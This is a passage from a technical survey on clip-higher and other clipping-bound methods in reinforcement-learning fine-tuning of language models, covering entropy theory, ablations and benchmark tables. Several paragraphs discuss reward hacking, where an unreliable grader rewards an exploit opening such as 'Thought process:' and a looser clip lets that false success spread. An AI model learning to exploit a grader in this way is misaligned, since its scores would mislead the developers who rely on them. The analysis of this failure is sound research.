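*VAPO* made seven changes to plain PPO, including clip-higher, and together they raised the score by 55 points, from 5% to 60%. Removing each change in turn lowered the score by between 5 and 49 points, and these losses add up to 123 points. Several of the changes must therefore depend on one another, so the 14 points lost by removing clip-higher are not its separate contribution. The results from *DAPO* and *VAPO* are compatible, because clip-higher can add little to a basic recipe while its removal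 from a recipe built around it lowers the score much more.

### Tests that change only the upper bound

*BandPO* ran a cleaner test, comparing plain GRPO (upper bound 1.2) with GRPO plus clip-higher (upper bound 1.28) and changing nothing else. It used four models, repeated each experiment three times, and split each batch of 256 into four updates. The scores below are averages over three mathematics competitions. "Mean" is the average accuracy over 32 attempts, and "any of 32" is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct.

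| Model | Mean, 1.2 | Mean, 1.28 | Any of 32, 1.2 | Any of 32, 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 32.6 | 40.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

Three models improved by two to three points on mean accuracy, and the 7B model got slightly worse. The 3B model's eight-point gain on "any of 32" is consistent with clip-higher preserving a wider range of approaches, but the other models gained much less. Part of the smallest model's gain may come from avoiding a training failure, since its plain GRPO run repeatedly collapsed at around step 340.

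Cui, Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on seven benchmarks, and verl's *Recipe* (2025) for their entropy methods lists the scores. The published average rose from 38.6 to 38.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 47.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. An unweighted average of the seven scores gives gains of 0.8 and 1.3 points, instead of the published 0.2 and 1.4.

Scores on individual benchmarks changed a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. The 32B model rose from 21.8% to 35.6% on AIME 2024 but fell from 84.2% to 77.2% on MATH-500. It improved on both AIME competitions and got worse on the other five benchmarks, though only slightly on some. The 7B model fell from 21.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2024. A developer who looked only at AIME 2024 would conclude that clip-higher greatly helped the 32B model and harmed the 7B model.

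*Part I* suggests that the effect depends on the model's earlier training. It tested base and aligned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A base model has learned only to predict text, while the aligned versions had also been trained to follow instructions and reason. A higher bound slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy in the aligned models, but it hardly changed entropy in the base models and sometimes reduced their accuracy.

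The study attributes this to the base models' clip fraction of only about 0.3%, which left little clipping to relax. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues measured an even lower fraction, 0.1%, and a small fraction can still include the tokens that matter most. *DAPO* and *VAPO* also started from a base model, though a much larger one, and both reported gains. Being a base model therefore does not reliably predict whether clip-higher will help.

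On programming problems, *Learning on the Job* (2025) found a much clearer benefit. With Qwen3-8B, entropy fell steadily and test accuracy was poor under the standard bound of 1.2, whereas entropy rose and accuracy improved greatly under a higher bound.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model with an unusual hybrid architecture, found clip-higher less effective in a set-up with 16 updates per batch and replaced it with a different kind of clipping. *DAPO* also used 16 updates, so that number alone cannot explain the difference in results.

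#### Is 0.28 the right value?

*DAPO* describes 0.28 as a good balance but reports no runs at other values above 0.2. *Part I* tried values from 0.2 to 0.32 on aligned models. The 4B model kept improving up to 0.32, while the 8B model did best at 0.28. Since the range ended at 0.32, the best value for the 4B model could be higher.

Raising the bound further eventually hurts performance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that entropy fell early in training at every setting, but with larger values of ε_high it later recovered and kept growing. Performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too much. A model whose output is too random may fail nearly every problem, which leaves few successes to learn from.

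The choice of upper bound also seems to affect how well a model eventually performs, not only how fast it trains. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) varied the upper bound in the *DAPO* objective and estimated where performance would plateau. The estimated plateau rose with the bound up to an optimal range and then fell. If this holds more widely, longer training will not make up for a badly chosen bound.

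### How 0.28 became a standard setting

By August 2025, most work simply copied 0.28 from *DAPO*, according to *Part I*. The value was still common in 2026 research. *BandPO* used bounds of 0.8 and 1.28 to represent the best existing asymmetric clipping, and *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), a study of training with few examples, set ε_high to 0.28 for its clip-higher baseline. Some recipes vary the lower bound slightly. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) used 0.22 for ε_low and 0.28 for ε_high.

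Training libraries also make the setting easy to adopt. verl's example configuration and RLinf's *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization (DAPO)* both use 0.2 for the lower bound and 0.28 for the upper. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* gives 0.28 as an example upper bound. AReaL has separate settings for the two bounds, with a default of 0.2 for the lower one (Zeng, 2025, *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO)*).

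These examples make 0.28 a conventional starting point, but they are not evidence of how many companies use it to train commercial models. *DAPO* made 16 updates per batch and *BandPO* made four, so copying the bound without the rest of the recipe can have quite different effects.

### A setting developed for reliable rewards

Yu and colleagues introduced clip-higher alongside a rule-based reward that they expected to be hard to exploit. Because they had removed the KL penalty, clip-higher loosened one of the few remaining limits on how fast the policy could change.

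The experiments that followed mostly used mathematics or programming problems, where a program can check the answer. When accuracy improves on such problems, the extra room for rare tokens has probably helped the model find better solutions. With an unreliable grader, the first token of an exploit such as "Thought process:" gets the same room, because the clip applies equally to false and real successes.

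Even the rule-based reward measured ability imperfectly. It included a length penalty, so it depended on more than correctness. Yu and colleagues also found that the final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on the validation problems. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning the model had learned details of the training problems that did not carry over to new ones.

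## Why do the two bounds push entropy in opposite directions?

Yu and colleagues argued from examples that raising the upper bound would preserve entropy and loosening the lower bound would reduce it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed both bounds mathematically in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They concluded that clipping at the upper bound lowers entropy and clipping at the lower bound raises it, provided that the model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained language models do.

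"Clip-high" and clip-higher have opposite effects on entropy, despite their similar names. "Clip-high" in the paper's title means upper clipping, which lowers entropy. Clip-higher raises the upper bound, which makes upper clipping rarer and so raises entropy.

| Change to the bounds | Effect on clipping | Expected effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the upper bound (clip-higher) | Less upper clipping | Higher |
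| Reduce the upper bound | More upper clipping | Lower |
| Raise the lower bound | More lower clipping | Higher |
| Reduce the lower bound | Less lower clipping | Lower |

### What clipping does to a rare token

Suppose a model starts its responses with either a standard word, with probability 0.99, or a rare one, with probability 0.01. Suppose also that, without clipping, training on one batch would double the rare word's probability if it scored well and halve it if it scored badly. The table assumes that a clipped word stops exactly at its bound.

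| What happens to the rare word | Its probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores badly, no clipping | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| Scores badly, stops at the lower bound of 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.047 |
| Before training | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Scores well, stops at the upper bound of 1.2 | 0.012 | 0.065 |
| Scores well, stops at the upper bound of 1.28 | 0.0128 | 0.069 |
| Scores well, no clipping | 0.020 | 0.098 |

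Upper clipping limits a rise in probability that would have spread the distribution out, so entropy rises only to 0.065, where the same update without clipping would have raised it to 0.098. Lower clipping limits a fall in probability that would have narrowed the distribution, so entropy falls only to 0.047 instead of the unclipped 0.031.

Both kinds of clipping act only on the rare word, because the standard word's ratio never comes near a bound. When the rare word's probability doubles, the standard word's probability drops only from 0.99 to 0.98, a ratio of 0.99.

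### Three contributions to the change in entropy

The surprise of a token is −ln π, where π is its probability under the current policy, and entropy is the average surprise. Let *s* be a token's surprise minus that average:

$$s = -\ln \pi - H$$

In the example, *s* is about +4.55 for the rare word and −0.05 for the standard one. Park and colleagues show that one update changes the entropy at a given position in the text by approximately

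$$\Delta H \approx \eta\, d\,\big(\,\mathbb{E}[A s] \;+\; p_{\text{low}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{low}}[\max(-A,0)\, s] \;-\; p_{\text{high}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{high}}[\max(A,0)\, s]\,\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate and *d* is how often the old policy reaches that position. The averages are over tokens drawn from the current policy. *p*_low is the chance that such a token has a ratio below the lower bound, and E_low is the average over those tokens. *p*_high and E_high are defined the same way for ratios above the upper bound.

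The first term is the reward's effect on entropy without clipping. It is negative when the tokens that score well are mostly ones the model already favours, because reinforcing them makes the model more certain. This is common once a model is fairly good at a task. The term is positive if unusual tokens score well.

The second term adds back the entropy that the blocked penalties would have removed. The size of the penalty is max(−*A*, 0), which is zero for well-scored tokens. When the clipped tokens are rarer than average, *s* is positive and clipping at the lower bound raises entropy.

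The third term subtracts the entropy that the blocked rewards would have added. When the clipped tokens are rare, upper clipping lowers entropy. If a bound is so loose that no token crosses it, its term is zero.

This formula is for the natural policy gradient, which multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on its gradient, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For the ordinary policy gradient, Park and colleagues derive a formula with the same three parts but a different weight for each token.

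*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a compatible result by treating the clip as a mask that blocks some tokens' gradients. In that analysis, raising a token's probability usually lowers entropy if the token is already likely and increases it if the token is unlikely.

### Why the signs depend on a few likely tokens

Upper clipping can also act on common tokens. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the likelier one scores well. If upper clipping stops its probability at 0.72, entropy is 0.59. If the probability rose to 0.80 instead, entropy would be 0.50. Upper clipping keeps entropy higher here because it blocks a rise that would have made the model more certain.

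A token's *s* is positive if its probability is below *e*^−H and negative if it is above. When one token has nearly all the probability, entropy is close to zero and this threshold is close to 1, so every other token falls below it. The dominant token is already too likely for its ratio to reach the upper bound, so upper clipping can only affect the rarer tokens.

If every token is equally likely, each one sits exactly on the line, so *s* is zero and clipping has no first-order effect on entropy. Park and colleagues tested this on a randomly initialized 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the training data. The result fits the theory, but the test is weak. Clipping almost never occurred with bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, so they had to tighten them to 0.98 and 1.02. Entropy may have stayed flat partly because the model hardly changed.

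#### How far the proof reaches

The proof that the signs hold requires one token to dominate. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its conditions work out to a probability of at least 98.7% for the top token. Park and colleagues measured how often real models come close to this:

| Model and data | Positions where the top token has at least 90% | At least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before training | 78% | 63% |
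| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after 360 steps | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, five datasets | 85–92% | 76–86% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct, five datasets | 66–82% | 50–70% |

The proof therefore covers most positions in Qwen's responses but sometimes only half of those in Llama's. The positions it misses may also be the most important. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model tends to be most uncertain where it begins a line of reasoning or connects one step to the next. A response is most likely to change direction at these points.

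The proof also covers only one preceding update, made on a sample of the dominant token. It leaves out the case in *DAPO*'s argument, where the model samples the rare token and training raises that token's probability.

The formula simplifies training in three ways. It assumes a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, so learning in one context doesn't affect another. In a real model, all contexts share the same weights. The formula also keeps only first-order terms, so it is accurate only for small steps. And it describes plain or natural gradient updates, while developers usually train language models with AdamW. The case for the theory therefore depends heavily on experiments.

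### Using random rewards to isolate clipping

When a coin flip decides the reward, a token's advantage doesn't depend on the token's probability. The reward term then averages to zero, so any steady first-order change in entropy must come from clipping. Earlier estimates that left out clipping would predict constant entropy in this setting, as Chen and colleagues noted.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with coin-flip rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used 16 updates per batch and repeated each setting three times. Raising the upper bound increased entropy, and reducing the lower bound decreased it. With the standard bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, entropy fell, so upper clipping had the stronger effect. Entropy also fell under symmetric bounds in small Llama and OLMo models, and a KL penalty did not change the direction of these effects.

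When rewards are real rather than random, the reward term also affects entropy. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers. Entropy was higher than with the standard bounds when they removed upper clipping, and lower when they removed lower clipping. Without upper clipping, entropy still fell over time, whereas it had risen under random rewards. They attribute this difference to real rewards suppressing incorrect lines of reasoning. Removing upper clipping can therefore slow entropy collapse without preventing it.

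#### A test with identical copies

In ordinary comparisons, two runs with different bounds soon generate different responses, so later differences in entropy have several possible causes. To avoid this, Park and colleagues gave a Qwen2.5-3B model one AdamW update and then made four identical copies, including the optimiser's stored averages. Each copy received the same second update, except that one had no clipping, two had one kind each, and one had both. They repeated this 18 times, using checkpoints from several stages of training, and measured entropy on the same text for all four copies.

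| Kind of clipping switched on | Change in entropy, other kind off | Change in entropy, other kind on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Upper | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

This is the most direct evidence for the opposing effects, since clipping was the only difference between the copies. It also shows that the effects still occur with AdamW and shared weights. Upper clipping had two to three times the effect of lower clipping. Each change is tiny, but the changes can add up over the hundreds or thousands of updates in a training run.

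The reward term has been harder to confirm. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tracked two versions of it during training and found only weak correlations with the actual changes in entropy. The study suggests that AdamW is responsible, because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* had much more success with a related formula, which correctly predicted 95.5% of the time whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints, excluding one failed run.

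The two results are compatible. The second formula uses the change in each token's score directly, whereas the first uses an estimate of that change based on the advantages. The link between scores and entropy therefore seems sound, and the difficulty is predicting how the optimiser will change the scores.

### Effects on repeated attempts

To see whether the extra entropy helps, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the *DAPO* mathematics problems and tested it on four benchmarks. They reported average accuracy over 32 attempts and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. The figures below are averages over the four benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

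| Setting | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bounds | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower clipping | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
| No upper clipping | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

Removing upper clipping raised pass@32 by five points and left average accuracy almost unchanged. More than half of the gain came from AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%, or from about 7.9 to 11.5 of the 30 questions solved at least once. Average accuracy there was nearly the same, 14.6% compared with 14.3%, so the model spread a similar number of correct answers over more problems.

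The change also made results less stable. On MATH500, pass@32 fell slightly, from 88.3% to 85.7%, and its standard deviation across the three runs rose from 1.2 to 11.3 points, so at least one run must have done much worse than the others.

Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of bounds, setting ε_high between 0.2 and 0.3 and ε_low between 0.1 and 0.3. Entropy was strongly correlated with pass@32 on GSM8K but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. It was also sensitive to small changes in the lower bound. With ε_low at 0.1, entropy grew out of control at all three upper bounds, but at 0.15 it did not. A developer who tightens the lower bound to prevent entropy collapse could easily tighten it too far and cause this uncontrolled growth.

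### Comparing four changes to the bounds

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested each bound separately with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also trained on the *DAPO* problems. It tried clip-higher, a lower bound of 0.72 (Clip-Lower), a lower bound of 0.88 (Clip-Tighter), and no clipping. Every run made four updates per batch. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each problem.

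| Setting | Bounds | Final entropy | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-higher | 0.8 and 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Lower | 0.72 and 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 and 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | None | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

Entropy moved in the predicted direction in every case. Clip-Higher had by far the largest effect and was the only change that raised entropy above its starting level of about 0.37. Clip-Lower hardly reduced entropy, but entropy in the standard run had already fallen to 0.018, so it had little room to fall further.

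Removing all clipping raised entropy compared with the standard bounds, which agrees with the finding that upper clipping has the stronger effect. But entropy was only 0.067, compared with 0.539 under clip-higher. This suggests that lower clipping matters more when the upper bound is loose. Clip-higher lets the probabilities of rare tokens grow while the lower bound still limits how far they can fall, and removing both bounds also removes that limit. The study doesn't test this explanation, which would require a run with the lower bound but no upper bound.

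The same study shows how much the reward contributes to the fall in entropy. With one update per batch, the clip cannot act, but entropy still fell from about 0.37 to 0.12. With four updates and the standard bounds, it fell to 0.018. Under clip-higher, extra updates instead made entropy rise faster.

#### Why it matters which tokens the clip removes

Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages reduced entropy to 0.015, while training only on those with zero or negative advantages raised it to 0.884. The study concludes that positive-advantage tokens are the main cause of entropy collapse. Upper clipping also lowers entropy, even though it removes the gradients of positive-advantage tokens.

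In another of the study's experiments, the researchers removed the gradients of a few randomly chosen positive-advantage tokens, and entropy ended at 0.058 instead of 0.018. A random choice mostly hits common tokens because they appear more often, so it weakens the updates that make the model more certain. Upper clipping has the opposite effect because it mostly hits rare tokens, whose updates would make the model less certain.

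#### Accuracy did not follow entropy

Clip-higher had the best pass@64, 2.5 points above the standard bounds, but its average accuracy was one point lower. Park and colleagues also found a gain on repeated attempts, but almost no change in average accuracy. Clip-Tighter had more than twice the entropy of the standard run and did worse on both measures.

On tasks outside mathematics, clip-higher did worst of the five settings. Its average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 5.9%, compared with 12.4% for the standard bounds. It did slightly better than the standard bounds at following instructions, at 31.4% to 29.8%.

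Small differences in these scores deserve little weight, because the study doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs. It also chose which checkpoint to evaluate by its AIME 2025 score but reported entropy at the end of training, so the scores and entropy values may come from different stages of the same run.

### Does higher entropy mean useful variety?

Entropy tracks how varied a model's wording is. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, the correlation between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in the responses was 0.88. Entropy's correlation with average accuracy was much less consistent, and its sign changed across tests and models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench and +0.42 on AIME 2024. On the instruction-following test, it was +0.63 for the Qwen model and −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

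Low entropy did not always reduce accuracy. One method in the study averaged 45.5% accuracy on mathematics, slightly above the standard run, with a final entropy of only 0.017. Another averaged 45.4% while keeping entropy at 0.31, so models can evidently improve with or without a large loss of entropy.

One reason is that entropy counts right and wrong responses in the same way. Suppose one model chooses equally among four correct solutions to a problem, and another chooses equally among one correct solution and three wrong ones. Over whole responses, both have an entropy of 1.39, but the first is always right and the second is right a quarter of the time. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates these cases by splitting the entropy of whole responses into three parts:

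$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{outcome}) + p_+\,H(\text{response} \mid \text{success}) + p_-\,H(\text{response} \mid \text{failure})$$

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the chances of success and failure. The first part measures uncertainty about whether the model will succeed. The second measures variety among successful responses, and the third measures variety among failed ones. A fall in total entropy could mean that the model has stopped making various mistakes, or that it now solves the problem in only one way.

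In that study, all 12 trained models had higher average next-token entropy in failed responses than in successful ones. A stricter comparison on the same questions found a clear difference in 10 of them. The *DAPO* recipe had the best MATH500 score at 7B, but two other methods had a higher pass@64. All the models the study could assess had also lost some variety in their correct solution strategies. Each model was trained only once, so the rankings could change with repeated runs.

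Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Diversity* that raising entropy indiscriminately tends to produce more varied errors, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. They propose effective entropy, the sum of −π ln π over correct responses only, where π is the probability of the whole response. In the example above, effective entropy is 1.39 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. They acknowledge that the measure still mixes correctness with variety. A model that always gives the same correct response scores zero.

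Adding effective entropy to the GRPO objective improved average accuracy in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models also used more distinct strategies on MATH500 problems when compared on equal numbers of correct responses. This suggests that variety among correct responses is worth encouraging, but it doesn't show that clip-higher produces such variety.

A higher pass@k does not by itself show that a model is using more varied methods. If the model's chance of solving a problem rises from 5% to 10% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rises from 81% to 97%, even if it uses the same method every time. The AIME 2024 result from Park and colleagues is stronger evidence than most because pass@32 rose while average accuracy stayed the same, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning behind the additional correct answers was sound.

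Entropy can also rise as useful variety shrinks. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with the *DAPO* recipe and found that clip-higher prevented entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. Early in training, the model's responses used varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but between steps 80 and 200 they settled into rigid patterns built around words such as "so" and "let".

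A flawed grader makes useful variety even harder to identify. Effective entropy uses the grader's scores to determine which responses are correct, so an answer that earned full marks for opening with "Thought process:" would count as valid. Higher entropy after loosening the upper bound could then come from new solutions, new mistakes or new ways of exploiting the reward.

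## What happens when the bounds adapt, change their measure or disappear?

Clip-higher keeps its upper bound fixed throughout training. Later methods move the bounds during training, measure the policy's change in another way, or keep the gradient of tokens that have passed a bound. These methods differ widely in how much one batch can raise a rare token's probability when its response scores well. For a token that starts at 0.01, the highest probability allowed ranges from 0.012 to 0.21, and some methods set no limit.

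### Adjusting the upper bound to entropy

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proposed ADAPO, which controls entropy by adjusting the upper bound, which ε_high sets. The lower bound stays at 0.8. ε_high starts at 0.28, and ADAPO regularly compares the policy's entropy with its value at the start of training. It multiplies ε_high by 1.05 if entropy is below that value, up to a maximum of 0.32, and by 0.95 if entropy is above it, down to a minimum of 0.2.

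This range is narrow, so ADAPO keeps most of the ordinary clip's protection. A token with probability 0.01 can rise to at most 0.012 in one batch at the tightest setting and 0.0132 at the loosest. At the loosest setting, a token that ended every batch at its cap would take 15 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 16 at a fixed bound of 1.28. But ADAPO responds to changes in entropy regardless of their cause. If a grader wrongly rewards one stock opening and the model settles on it, entropy falls and ADAPO raises the bound for every rare token, useful or not.

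Petrenko and colleagues tested ADAPO on AIME problems and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which the model writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps. The clipped methods went through each batch twice. RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, made only one update per batch, so clipping could not affect it. The table shows Qwen3-32B's scores in percent, averaged over three training runs.

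| Method | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (1.2) | 67 | 46 | 51 | 36 |
| Clip-higher (1.28) | 73 | 52 | 43 | 31 |
| ADAPO (1.2 to 1.32) | 78 | 58 | 46 | 34 |
| RLOO | 77 | 61 | 53 | 39 |

ADAPO beat both fixed bounds on AppWorld, but plain GRPO beat ADAPO and clip-higher on AIME. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's earlier training had already covered AIME-style problems heavily, whereas AppWorld still required the model to discover new behaviour. The AIME scores are slightly inflated for every method because the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its test score. The clip-higher runs also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the bound was not the only difference between clip-higher and GRPO.

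Entropy on AIME rose to about six times its starting level under clip-higher and three times under ADAPO, so ADAPO's controller slowed the growth but didn't stop it. ADAPO can't reduce the upper bound below 1.2, and entropy rose by 40% even in the GRPO runs, where the bound stayed at 1.2.

RLOO had the best score in three of the four columns. Much of the benefit of a looser bound may therefore come from reducing the harm caused by reusing batches. A developer can avoid that harm by making only one update per batch, though this slows training.

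#### Rounding can shift the bounds

Common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, before computing ratios. Petrenko and colleagues found that this rounding made tokens hit the upper bound more often and the lower bound less often, which works against clip-higher. The rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when they removed it and trained in float16, a more precise format, training Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with clip-higher led to a rapid rise in entropy instead of entropy collapse.

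Rounding provably inflates the average ratio. For a token with probability near 0.01, however, the predicted inflation is less than 0.01%, while rounding can change an individual ratio by about 3%. This average inflation alone therefore doesn't explain such a large effect. Two teams that both set ε_high to 0.28 may be training with different effective bounds.

### Balancing rewards and penalties

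In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that tokens with negative advantages dominated the loss when they trained on stale samples, partly because the model wrote longer responses to the hard problems it tended to fail. The BAPO method moves both clipping bounds until tokens with positive advantages supply at least 40% of the loss.

At each update, the lower bound starts at 0.6 and the upper bound at 1.2. The program then raises the lower bound in steps of 0.02, to at most 0.9, and the upper bound in steps of 0.05, to at most 3.0. Raising the lower bound removes more penalties, and raising the upper bound lets more rewarded tokens contribute.

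BAPO weakens the protection from clipping much more than ADAPO does. At an upper bound of 3.0, a token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.03 in one batch and could pass 0.5 after four. The bound is also most likely to rise when successful responses are scarce or short. A lone success has the largest advantage, and a 30-token exploit adds few positive tokens to the balance. BAPO could therefore loosen the clip in the batches where a false success has the most influence. This follows from the rule, but Xi and colleagues evaluated their models on mathematics and did not test an unreliable grader.

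The gains over GRPO were modest in the main experiments. The table shows scores averaged over 16 attempts at each AIME competition, for models that Xi and colleagues had already trained on worked solutions.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| 7B | AIME 2025 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| 32B | AIME 2024 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| 32B | AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

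The largest of these gains over GRPO was 3.3 points, or one question out of 30. A small Llama-based model gained more on MATH, scoring 66.0% with BAPO and 58.4% with GRPO. BAPO also beat clip-higher at several levels of staleness.

#### Two tests of each bound

Before designing BAPO, Xi and colleagues changed one clipping bound at a time while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Raising the upper bound improved performance and reversed the fall in entropy, although entropy then grew quickly. Reducing the lower bound made performance worse and sped up entropy collapse.

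In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got a partly different result. Their baseline already used clip-higher, with bounds of 0.8 and 1.28. They removed one or both bounds only for tokens that had a probability below 0.1 under the old policy.

| Bound removed for rare tokens | Training reward | Entropy |
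|---|---|---|
| Upper | Little faster than the baseline | Stayed high |
| Lower | Much faster at first, then fell | Collapsed |
| Both | Fast and stable | No collapse |

In both tests, the entropy results fit the theory that upper clipping lowers entropy and lower clipping raises it. The tests differed in which bound limited learning. One possible reason is that the second test started with an upper bound of 1.28, so clip-higher may already have provided most of the benefit of loosening it. The models and the staleness of the samples also differed. In the second test at least, removing the upper bound for rare tokens did little to speed up the rise in reward.

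### Measuring how much probability moves

Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved, because clipping it restricts rare tokens too tightly and common ones too loosely. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2, so the clip removes its gradient, although the change is only 0.001. A token that rises from 0.9 to 0.999 has a ratio of 1.11 and keeps its gradient, although the change is 99 times as large.

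The theory behind PPO limits a divergence between whole distributions, such as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Total variation also equals half the average of |*r* − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, so the clip in effect estimates it from a single token. That estimate can be very noisy. Suppose one token rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and the only alternative falls from 0.99 to 0.98, so the total variation is 0.01. Sampling the rare token gives an estimate of 0.5, which is fifty times too high, and sampling the common one gives about 0.005. These estimates average to the true value, but the clip acts on each one separately.

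Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces the ratio test with a divergence test. A token loses its gradient if it meets either of these conditions, where *D* is the divergence and δ is a threshold:

- *A* > 0, *r* > 1 and *D* > δ
- *A* < 0, *r* < 1 and *D* > δ

Computing *D* over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO usually compares only the sampled token with everything else combined. If *p* is the token's old probability and *q* its current one, the two available measures are

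$$D_{\text{TV}} = |p-q|, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Qi and colleagues set the divergence limit δ to 0.15 or 0.2 for total variation and 0.05 for KL divergence. Their shortcut for estimating divergence misses changes among tokens other than the sampled one, but a version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

The two measures give different results for the example above. The rise from 0.001 to 0.002 passes both tests. The rise from 0.9 to 0.999 also passes the total variation test, because 0.099 is below either threshold, but its KL divergence is 0.37, far above 0.05. The KL divergence is large because the alternatives together lost 99% of their probability.

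The total variation version of DPPO does little to restrict common tokens. Qi and colleagues give a fall in a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 as an example of a dangerous change that the ratio clip allows. The fall is only 0.19, so their test also allows it at a threshold of 0.2, which they used in four of their five large experiments. At that threshold, DPPO mostly loosens the limit on rare tokens.

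#### What the theory guarantees

Qi and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much an update improves the expected reward. It equals the improvement that the objective predicts, minus an error term that grows with the divergence:

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

Here ξ is the largest possible reward, *T* is the maximum response length and *D*_max is the largest total variation at any position. For 1,000 tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and a *D*_max of 0.2, the error term is about 80,000, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The error term in a second version grows more slowly with length, but at 1,000 tokens it still exceeds 1 unless the average divergence is below 0.00025. The theory is a reason to measure divergence, but the thresholds are based on experiments.

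The reward in this proof is also whatever score the grader gives. If a grader gives higher scores to responses that open with "Thought process:", the guaranteed improvement could simply be an increase in such responses.

#### A limit between the two

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, keep the ratio but let its bounds depend on the token's old probability. Their method, Riemannian Isometric Policy Optimization (RIPO), uses an approximation in which each token adds ½*p*(*r* − 1)² to the KL divergence. At a ratio of 1.2, a token that started at 0.8 adds 0.016, while one that started at 0.01 adds only 0.0002. RIPO gives every token the same allowance by setting

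$$|r-1| \le \sqrt{\delta/p}$$

With δ at 0.02, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.024, and one with probability 0.8 can rise to about 0.93. Cai and colleagues report a relative improvement over GRPO of up to 60% on AIME 2024, though a relative gain can look large when the starting score is low.

Before a well-scored token loses its gradient, its probability can rise by at most ε*p* with an ordinary ratio clip, √(δ*p*) with RIPO and δ with DPPO's total variation test. The next table gives the resulting caps on that probability.

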